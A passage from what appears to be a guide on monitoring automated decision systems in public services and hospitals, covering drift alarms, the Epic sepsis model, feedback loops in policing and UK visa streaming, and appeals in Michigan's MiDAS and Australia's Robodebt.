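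A CUSUM is best at detecting the size of decline the analyst designed it for. This one would be slow to detect a fall to 23%, because a typical month at that level would lower the total. The office estimated the 24% baseline from 5,000 flags, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the true figure was 23.4%, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

### Many measures and small groups

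Most offices monitor more than one measure. An office that runs 30 independent tests a month at the 5% level should expect one or two false alarms a month, with at least one in 79% of months. One-sided limits at three standard errors would reduce this to about one false alarm every two years, but the office would detect real declines more slowly. Thirty CUSUM charts with the lower limit of 3 would produce about five false alarms a year.

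The office could sensibly reserve its most sensitive alarms for a few measures that would justify changing or stopping the system if they got worse, such as overall precision and the rate of wrong flags in groups it already worries about. Alarms on other measures can prompt a quick look. If an analyst searches 20 groups and finds one for which the system did badly, they should confirm the result with the next month's data before reporting it.

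Small groups have the opposite problem, because their charts may never raise an alarm. The model flags about 54 four-weekly earners a month, with a precision of about 7%. The chart's lower limit, three standard errors below that, is less than zero, so it would give no alarm even if every flag were wrong. The office could pool a year's results, which gives a usable limit of about 4%. In the meantime, it could monitor the share of the group's claims that the model flags, which is normally 16% of about 340 claims a month, with an upper limit of about 22%. If that share doubled, the office would see it within a month, but would still have to investigate whether the extra flags were wrong.

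### How often to check

Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring interval as an open question in their NIST report. Part of the answer is that less frequent checks can detect some declines sooner. If the benefit office checked precision weekly with a limit at three standard errors, it would need about 17 months on average to detect a fall to 20%, because a week has only 96 flags and the limit would drop to 11%. Quarterly checks would detect the fall in about five months. Frequent checks are still better for sudden failures, such as a broken data feed.

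The office could check its data feeds daily, score distributions weekly, precision monthly using a CUSUM chart, and calibration and subgroups quarterly. It should also run an extra check whenever the form, the law or a supplier's software changes.

*SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews of calibration and subgroup AUC. The plan requires revalidation if AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Fixed triggers are better than a promise to "monitor regularly", but they have to suit the data. If the benefit office read "10%" as a relative change, a rise from 2% to 2.2% would be enough to trigger revalidation. In a random audit of 1,000 claims, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than half the time.

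### Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, the official with the power to stop the system must first decide whether to keep using it during the investigation. An immediate override, a suspension across a whole unit and a return to service each need someone responsible, according to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Health Data Management's report on a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the US healthcare safety organisation ECRI.

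The analyst should then look for a data fault, because data faults are usually quick to check for and can look like any other kind of drift. The analyst should count blank fields, check units and date ranges, confirm which model version ran, and put some old claims through the live system to see whether they get the same scores as before. The outcome data also need checking, because if the case-management system has stopped passing on half of the overpayment findings, precision will appear to fall sharply even though the model is working as well as before.

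If the data are sound, the analyst should calculate precision for each type of claim to check whether a change in the mix of cases explains the decline. Suppose 60% of flags used to concern single people, with a precision of 30%, and 40% concerned families, with a precision of 15%, which gives 24% overall. If families now make up two-thirds of the flags, overall precision will fall to 20% even though precision within each group has not changed.

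New guidance or a heavier workload may also lead investigators to find fewer overpayments in the same files. The office can test this by giving today's investigators a sample of last year's closed cases without showing them the original findings. If they find clearly fewer overpayments than the original investigations did, at least part of the decline comes from a change in how cases are investigated.

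In medicine, a model's performance can appear to decline because treatment works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm, which changes the outcomes used to evaluate the model. If 25 of 100 flagged patients would have become seriously ill without early treatment, and treatment prevents this in 5 of them, the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 25%.

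The analyst checks last for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because it is the hardest cause to prove. This means looking for claims with the same details as earlier ones but different outcomes, and then for an explanation such as a new law or a new pay cycle. The last month in which the CUSUM total was zero gives a rough date for the start of the decline, and a log of changes to the law, the form, the guidance and the suppliers may show what happened around that time. Several causes can coincide, so the analyst stops after finding one data fault only if correcting it restores the old precision. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, retraining would be the wrong response to a data fault such as wages recorded in pence.

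### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%.

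Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers' lower figure does not show that the model had declined. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. A hospital that used Epic's figure as its baseline would have raised an alarm on the first day, even without any drift.

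Alerts from a sepsis model rose suddenly when the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients triggering alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers thought that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients could explain the higher share. Cancellations alone would have raised it only to 14%, even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert.

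Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Nobody had measured whether the model had become less accurate, and this wasn't measured in the study either. Pausing was still reasonable, because even accurate alerts can be too many for staff to handle, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19 patients.

Other validations of the first model reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic replaced the model's fixed coefficients in a second version, which, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, trains on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through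 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They compared the systems at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was clearly better. The hospitals kept calculating the first version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision was 7% to 14%. Without those scores, Michigan might have compared the second version's 13% precision with the 12% from 2021 and concluded that nothing had improved, even though the 2021 figure came from a different definition of sepsis and an alert setting that caught only a third of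 cases.

The results also show why a hospital needs its own baseline and threshold. A threshold score of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Precision also depends on whether the hospital counts patients or individual predictions. It was 13% to 26% per patient but only 2% to 4% for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours. A monitoring team that switched from the first count to the second would see precision fall sharply even if the system's performance had not changed.

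This is good evidence about performance shortly after launch, but the study did not track the model month by month, so it cannot show whether accuracy lasted. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because the definition of sepsis depended partly on orders for antibiotics and cultures, which an alert can prompt. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large overstatement less likely. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

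### National monitoring of medical AI

Few developers of medical AI seem to plan for monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, cites research by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included plans for surveillance after deployment. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure real-world performance, including how to detect and respond to changes over time, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's own research programme on detecting changed inputs, monitoring outputs and understanding why performance changes.

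On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish its results on public dashboards. If that is right, useful results may not arrive before 2028.

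Data from many hospitals could make it much easier to find out why a device's performance has declined. If its precision falls everywhere in the same month, the developer's latest update is a likely cause, whereas a fall at only one hospital suggests a local data fault or a change in practice. Local checks would still be needed, because a national average could stay level while one hospital's results fell sharply.

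### Records and tests

A reviewer should ask what size of decline the office wants to detect and how long its alarm would take on average. If nobody has calculated this, the office may have limits that look strict and almost never work. The files should also contain:

- every monitored measure, with its baseline counts, limit, review interval and the person who receives the alarm;
- a log of all alarms, including false ones, with the date of each diagnosis and the evidence for it;
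- a dated list of changes to data feeds, forms, guidance, law and software;
- the definition of the outcome and the unit of counting, with the date of any change.

The most revealing test is to plant a fault in a copy of the monitoring data. The reviewer can multiply a day's wages by 100 and see whether anyone notices by the next morning. To test for a slower decline, the reviewer can take a year of past results, relabel 17 correct flags a month as wrong, and count the months until the alarm goes off. If a subgroup's chart has never raised an alarm, the reviewer should check that the measure can reach the chart's limit.

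## When a system's decisions distort the data used to correct it

When a system's accuracy declines, it is usually retrained on recent cases. This works if the world has changed and the recent records reflect the change, but it can make the problem worse if the system's own decisions shaped those records, because the new model then learns the old one's mistakes. In this self-reinforcing loop, errors persist or grow with each update, and every new version may still pass its tests because the test cases come from the same records.

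### Where a loop can enter

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops into five types, based on which part of the process a decision alters. The table applies these types to the benefit office.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who enters the caseload | People who went through a wrongful investigation do not claim again |
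| Individual | The people themselves | A suspended payment pushes a claimant into irregular work |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | "Previously investigated" raises the next score, even if the investigation found nothing |
| Outcome | What happens, or what staff record as having happened | A letter prompts a flagged claimant to correct an income figure before any overpayment |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only flagged claims receive a finding |

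Each type of feedback loop needs a different repair. Random audits of unflagged claims would fill the gap in the training data but would provide no data on people who no longer apply. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a refused loan can change a person's finances, their credit score and the lender's training data.

Feedback loops can also reduce errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends content to 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, the system at first underestimated the second group's interests, and the users' later clicks corrected the error. In another run, users left if they received no recommendation, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. The researchers chose the starting conditions, so these runs show that both outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

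### Two districts with the same overpayment rate

Suppose the benefit office covers two districts, North and South, with 50,000 claims each and equal rates of overpayment. Out of habit, it makes 3,000 of its 5,000 yearly checks in North. If 24% of checks in either district find an overpayment, the office will find 720 in North and 480 in South. A manager who allocates next year's checks in proportion to these findings will again send 60% of them to North, and repeating this each year will not correct the imbalance. If the manager instead sends every check to the district with more findings, the office will find 1,200 overpayments in North next year and none in South.

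Retraining can build the same imbalance into the model. If the developers label unchecked claims as correct, their data will show overpayments in 1.44% of North's claims and 0.96% of South's. The new model will treat a North address as a sign of risk, so more claims from North will cross the threshold.

The office could spot the problem by dividing discoveries by checks, which gives 24% in both districts. Many offices report only the discoveries.

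The loop also exaggerates real differences. Suppose checks succeed 11% of the time in South and 10% in North, and the office starts by splitting its checks equally. If it allocates each year's checks in proportion to the previous year's discoveries, South's share will reach 72% after ten years and 92% after 25. A split in proportion to the actual rates would give South 52%.

### The predictive-policing studies

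Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an urn contains red and black balls, with each colour representing past incidents in one of two areas. Each day, a single officer goes to the area that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

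If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. In 95% of runs, an urn that starts with three red and two black balls settles between 19% and 93% red. Starting with 60 red and 40 black narrows the range to about 50% to 69%, but the range is still centred on the starting share of 60%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

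That last result is not obviously wrong, because an office that only wanted to maximise discoveries would also send everyone to the area with the 11% rate. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that police presence should be proportional to crime. Even an office that rejects this assumption has a problem, because it would not find out if the neglected area's rate rose to 15%.

The researchers then used data from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with the second-highest area (379) and with a randomly chosen area (7). Based on estimated drug use, the top area should receive 56.7% of the police in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. In the simulated urn, its share rose to 100% in both. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it. The paper's formula then gives the top area long-run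 shares of about 60% and 66%.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran Oakland's police records of drug crime through the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction product. They compared the areas it targeted with an estimate, based on public health surveys, of where drug users lived. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use across races. When Lum and Isaac simulated police discovering extra crime in the targeted areas, the predictions moved further from the estimated crime rates.

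Critics raised several objections:

- PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crime, precisely because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits what the study shows about the company's product, but it also concedes that selective enforcement would distort predictions.
- PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.
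- The estimate assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as the research group HRDAG makes clear in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. Street dealing may well be more concentrated than drug use.
- PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have inherited the same bias from past policing.

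The mathematics shows convincingly that the loop can occur. But the Oakland work is a simulation, so it cannot show how strong the loop is in a police force that also responds to emergency calls and changes its priorities.

### The UK visa streaming tool

The UK Home Office used a tool that allegedly had a similar loop. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI), says that officials put visa applications through a "Streaming Tool" from 2015. The tool was an Access database that scored nationality, the past year's data on immigration offences by similar applicants, local risk profiles and details such as age and travel history, then used the scores to rate each application red, amber or green. The Home Office updated the tool every quarter, and its guidance listed "Previous Refusals" among the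 standard building blocks of streaming.

Officially, the rating did not determine the decision. In August 2019, officers were granting 99.5% of green-rated visitor applications from Africa and 55% of red-rated ones. A useful risk rating would also produce a gap, so these figures do not prove that the colour influenced anyone. But going against the colour could be harder than following it, because officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red-rated application, or to refuse a green-rated one without checks or adverse information to support the refusal.

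The alleged loop arose because the Home Office counted visa refusals as evidence of risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the department kept a list of suspect nationalities, whose applicants automatically received a red rating. A nationality could join the list because of a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, illegal working and visa refusals. A red rating made a refusal more likely, and each refusal helped keep the nationality on the list.

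The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, represented by the legal campaign group Foxglove, challenged the tool in court, partly because of this loop. Government lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would discontinue the tool and redesign the process by 30 October, according to their letter, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*. The department denied that the tool was discriminatory. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm, but the case ended before any court ruled. None of these documents gives the number of nationalities the loop kept on the list.

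Dividing discoveries by checks would not have solved this problem, because a refusal is the official's own decision. Suppose two nationalities each submit 1,000 equally sound applications. Officials refuse 50 from the first and, because red ratings make them more suspicious, 150 from the second. The refusal rates are 5% and 15%, so the second nationality appears three times as risky. To break the loop, the department would have to stop counting refusals as evidence of risk.

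The inspectorate later examined the replacement, a routing tool that sorts applications by complexity. In *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, a manager says that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", and that routing now influences decisions less. Inspectors sampled 100 applications and found no sign in 81 of them that routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the case notes said that the official had taken the routing into account, but staff said this was standard wording. The tool's equality assessment was about six months overdue for review and did not cover an age-based rule already in use.

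Inspectors also found what looks like an informal feedback loop. Staff at one decision centre had noticed that applications from certain visa offices often moved from the simple to the complex category, so they began sending all new applications from those offices to the officials who handled complex cases, regardless of the tool's result. Updating the software would not have revealed or corrected this practice.

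### When a good warning looks false

In medicine, the distortion often runs the other way. Successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm, so retraining on the resulting records can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients a year of a type that has a 50% risk of serious harm without treatment and a 15% risk with it. Staff treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 50%, staff treat all 1,000 patients, and 150 come to harm. A model retrained on that year's records predicts 15%, so the next year's patients receive no treatment and 500 come to harm. The following version predicts 50% again. If the hospital retrains every year, it will alternate between treating all of these patients and treating none of them.

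Combining all past years doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction then hovers around 30% and staff treat the patients in about four years out of seven. Retraining would be safe if the hospital recorded who received treatment and predicted the risk without treatment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) examines such a baseline predictor, which estimates what would happen if the system were not in use. Under certain conditions, retraining leaves this predictor almost unchanged. Its predictions will look too high compared with the outcomes of treated patients, so the monitoring team has to judge it against untreated ones.

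Decisions can also make a prediction come true. For example, a bank that charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar effect on their website, where recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20% and not recommending it lowered that chance by 20%. After repeated retraining, the model predicted clicks well but misjudged users' actual interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

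### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. Its performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

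Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ measures the error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error of any model on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Whether retraining leads to a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and the convexity γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. If

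ε < γ/β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. One of the paper's examples flips between 0 and 1 forever, much like the hospital above.

The theorem does not cover the two districts. Let θ be the predicted share of discoveries in North, and suppose the office gives North that share of its checks. A change in θ then shifts the actual share by the same amount, so ε = 1. For squared error, γ/β is also 1, so the theorem's condition just fails. Every split is stable, so a model that predicts 60% for North will be right every year, as will one that predicts 90%.

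Even a unique stable model may not be the best one. In the paper's coin example, the forecast affects how the coin lands. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%, a forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%, and retraining settles at 75%. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest average error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

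"Optimal" here refers only to accuracy, so an optimal model can be bad for the people concerned. A bank could reduce its prediction error by setting terms so harsh that certain borrowers almost always default. Someone still has to decide whether such outcomes are acceptable.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models must be close together if ε is small and the error function is well behaved. An office rarely knows ε, however, and neural networks generally violate the convexity condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. If successive versions of a model differ less and less, the office can infer that retraining is converging, but not that the resulting model is correct.

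### Testing the remedies

**Random exploration.** If the benefit office assigns a fifth of its checks to North or South by coin toss and allocates the rest by discoveries, North's share of checks falls from 60% to 58% in the first year. Its excess over 50% shrinks by a fifth every year, to about one percentage point after ten years. In the theory's terms, ε has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so the process now converges. If the success rates really are 10% and 11%, South's share settles at 59% instead of approaching 100%. This is still above the proportional share of 52%, so exploration limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

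**Correcting for the chance of observation.** The office can remove the bias faster by dividing each district's discoveries by its share of checks, which gives 720/0.6 = 1,200 for North and 480/0.4 = 1,200 for South. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records instead, which also removes the bias. The office would keep 40% of North's discoveries and 60% of South's, leaving 288 from each. Dividing wastes less data, but discarding works even if the office cannot alter the software. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly, while the corrected ones varied around the right ratio.

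Both versions fail if a district receives no checks. They also assume that a check is equally likely to detect an overpayment in every district. If investigators search harder in North because they expect more overpayments there, North will still look worse after the correction. Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution may not work when recorded crime does not track actual crime.

**An untouched comparison group** can show whether a model's precision has really fallen. Suppose the office sends a reminder letter to most of the 5,000 people flagged each year, and 15% of those who receive one turn out to be overpaid. The model's precision appears to have fallen from 24% to 15%. If the office withholds the letter from a random 500 of the people flagged and finds 120 overpayments among them (24%), the model is as precise as before and the letters are preventing overpayments. Withholding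 the letters allows about 45 overpayments that they would have prevented.

A hospital cannot withhold treatment from patients it believes to be in danger, but it may be able to introduce an AI system's warnings one ward at a time. Doctors still treat everyone as they normally would, and the wards without warnings provide a comparison. Once every ward has the system, there are no wards left to compare against, so the hospital should save the results for later versions.

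Each case needs a record of what staff did because of the system's output, and when. Without it, when a predicted harm does not happen, nobody can tell whether staff prevented it or the prediction was a false alarm. The record alone is not enough, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look most ill, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients may make the treatment look useless or harmful. But recording takes little effort, and the other remedies for intervention effects depend on it.

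The sensible approach for the benefit office is to weight each discovery according to how likely the case was to be checked, guarantee every district a minimum number of random checks, and record all letters and other interventions. A comparison group is worth adding whenever the office introduces something that could change the outcome itself.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures.

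It is unclear whether this covers a model that developers retrain once a year and leave unchanged in between. A narrow reading of "continue to learn" would cover only systems that update themselves. But yearly retraining can create the same loop more slowly, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading. Article 10 also requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. A hand-scored database like the visa tool might not count as an AI system under the Act, although it can contain the same loop.

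An organisation may need sensitive data to find a feedback loop that affects an ethnic or religious group, and Article 4a allows the use of such data for bias checks. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission beyond providers of high-risk systems because deployers' actions can also cause bias. For deployers, and for providers of other AI systems, the article specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Every organisation that relies on the article must record its reasons for using the data. According to a recital, the permission should apply early enough for providers to check for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

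The benefit office does not need Article 4a to compare districts or nationalities, because neither is a special category of data. Ordinary data protection law still applies. For ethnic origin, the counts the office saves before deleting the records should include each group's claims, checks and findings for every year, because a loop may become visible only over several rounds of retraining.

### Records and tests

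A reviewer should ask which entries in the training data would have been different if the system had never existed. If the developers cannot answer, they have probably not looked for loops. The files should also contain:

- the number of checks beside the number of discoveries, for every district and group;
- each case's chance of selection, and the weight it received in training;
- all letters, treatments and other interventions, with their dates;
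- a list of inputs and labels that record an official's decision instead of an independent outcome;
- the results of each retrained version on randomly selected cases, beside those of its predecessor.

The reviewer can also test for a feedback loop before the next release. The developers create two groups of invented cases with identical true outcomes and initially give one group 60% of the checks. They then run the full procedure, including selection, labelling and retraining, five times in a copy of the system. If the imbalance has not shrunk after the fifth round, the procedure cannot correct this kind of error. The developers should repeat the test with an intervention that prevents half of the predicted harm, to see whether the retrained model stops giving warnings that people still need.

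## Handling complaints, appeals and serious incidents

People affected by a decision often know about an error before monitoring detects it. For example, a claimant accused of hiding earnings knows at once that the extra wage in March came from an ordinary payday. The benefit office can use that knowledge to correct the claimant's case and to check whether the same fault has harmed anyone else, but it could correct individual cases for years without making that check.

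### From one complaint to everyone affected

Suppose a care worker paid every four weeks receives a demand to repay part of her benefit. The notice has to give her details she can dispute, such as "Our records show wages of £1,900 on 2 March and £1,900 on 30 March", so that she can see what went wrong, which she couldn't do if it said only "Your income did not match our records". The notice should also say that a model selected her claim, and explain how to appeal and by when.

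The reviewer should be someone other than the officer who issued the demand, and should be able to see the payslips, pause collection during the review and cancel the demand. A reviewer who can only check whether the officer followed the procedure will uphold the demand, because the officer did follow it.

Once the care worker has won, the office needs to classify the cause, which determines how far it has to look.

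| Cause | Correct the case | Correct the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk mistyped an income | Recalculate the benefit | Search for other implausible entries; add a check to the form |
| The model misread correct wages | Cancel the demand | Search for the same pay pattern; propose a change to the model |
| The rule has no basis in law | Cancel the demand | Stop using the rule; reopen every decision that relied on it |
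| The notice gave no usable reasons | Send a new notice and restart the appeal period | Do the same for everyone who received that letter |

The search should look for cases that share the cause of the error. Here the analyst looks for every flagged claim in which one employer paid two wages in a calendar month, under every model version that calculated monthly income in the same way. The model wrongly flags about 600 four-weekly earners a year, so if the fault is two years old, it has affected about 1,200 people. An office that deletes its logs after six months will find only about 300 of them.

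Searches also miss people, for example when an employer changes its payroll company and appears in the data as two employers. The analyst can test the search on complaints already known to involve the fault. If it finds 45 out of 50, it is probably missing about one affected person in ten, and the five complaints it missed may show why.

The office should then contact everyone it has found, without waiting for them to complain. It should cancel the demands, return any money with interest and call off debt collectors. It should also remove the "previously investigated" entry from the model's inputs, since that entry would raise these people's next scores. The office won't be able to check some old demands from its own records. It is fairer to treat those debts as unproven than to ask people for payslips from years ago.

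Finally, the analyst proposes changing how the model calculates income, and attaches the affected claims as test cases. Until the developers test and release the change, the model will keep wrongly flagging about 12 claimants a week who are paid every four weeks. The change will protect future claimants but won't return any money to past ones.

### What appeal figures leave out

Suppose the benefit office stops investigating flagged cases and demands repayment based on the flag alone. It sends 5,000 demands a year, of which 3,800 are wrong. Of the 3,800 people who owe nothing, 190 appeal and 150 win, a success rate of 79%. That rate leaves out the other 3,610, who may have paid because they were frightened, busy or unaware that they could object. A manager who wanted to make the system look accurate could instead report that appeals overturned only 3% of all demands (150 / 5,000).

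A real office would not know the figure of 3,800. From the appeals alone, it would know only that 150 demands were wrong and that 40 had been upheld on appeal, so the total number of wrong demands could be anywhere from 150 to 4,960.

The success rate also depends on who appeals. If another 60 people who really were overpaid appealed and lost, the rate would fall to 60% even though the model had not changed. Some groups also appeal more readily than others. If a trade union told four-weekly earners how to object, they might bring 60 of the 190 appeals, or 32%, although they received only 16% of the wrong demands. An analyst who ranked faults by number of appeals would overrate the fault affecting four-weekly earners and could overlook one that mostly affects people who never appeal.

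To estimate how many of the 4,810 unappealed demands were wrong, the office reviews a random sample of 200. The reviewers have the same evidence and powers as the appeal reviewers, and the office has to contact the people in the sample itself to get that evidence. If 150 of the 200 demands are wrong, about 3,600 of the unappealed demands were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 3,300 to 3,900. The office should also recheck the 40 failed appeals, because in this example all of those people had been paid correctly.

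Appeals are still better than the sample for discovering new kinds of fault, because appellants explain what happened to them. The sample shows how common each fault is. Even three successful appeals with the same cause should be enough for the office to start a search.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could make a fraud finding without a staff decision. Local television station FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) that innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

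Many of the errors came from averaging wages. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week. The claimant truthfully reported no earnings for the last eight weeks, but appears to have hidden $500 in each of them.

Appeals offered weak protection because many people did not know what they were accused of, or even that they had been accused. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts people no longer checked and treated a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud. In April 2016, about a year after FOX 17 began reporting the false accusations, the state's Auditor General told the agency to explain its accusations better.

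By then the agency had stopped the automatic findings, but it had not corrected the old ones. It reviewed more than 20,000 of them during 2016. Michigan Public (2016) reported in December that 93% of those reviewed had been wrong, and that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, was calling for a review of every automatic finding. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and staff had handled to some extent. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

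The second figure is in some ways more worrying, because people had been involved in those decisions. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. An employee who accepts the averaged figure will reach the same wrong answer as the computer, so the agency had to end automatic decisions and also stop treating averages as evidence.

If the unreviewed half of the second group resembled the reviewed half, the agency made more than 30,000 wrong fraud findings. Bridge Michigan, a news site, says the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. That figure may be somewhat high, because the agency upheld about half of the cases that involved staff.

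The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle a class action in autumn 2022, seven years after the automatic findings ended. The settlement came to less than $700 for each wrong finding, not counting money the agency had already returned. The agency also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that the new system would give staff easier access to the agency's data and let them make changes faster. Both would have helped in 2015 with finding every case that had averaged wages.

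### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt applied a similar rule to a whole year's income. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The scheme began in 2015 and relied heavily on "income averaging". By November 2019 it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports.

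Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and spends the other half on benefits has an income of A$26,000 in that year's tax records. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department then asked people to disprove debts calculated this way, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

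Robodebt used no machine learning. Its arithmetic worked as designed, so the software would have passed a test against its specification. But the specification broke the law, which based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

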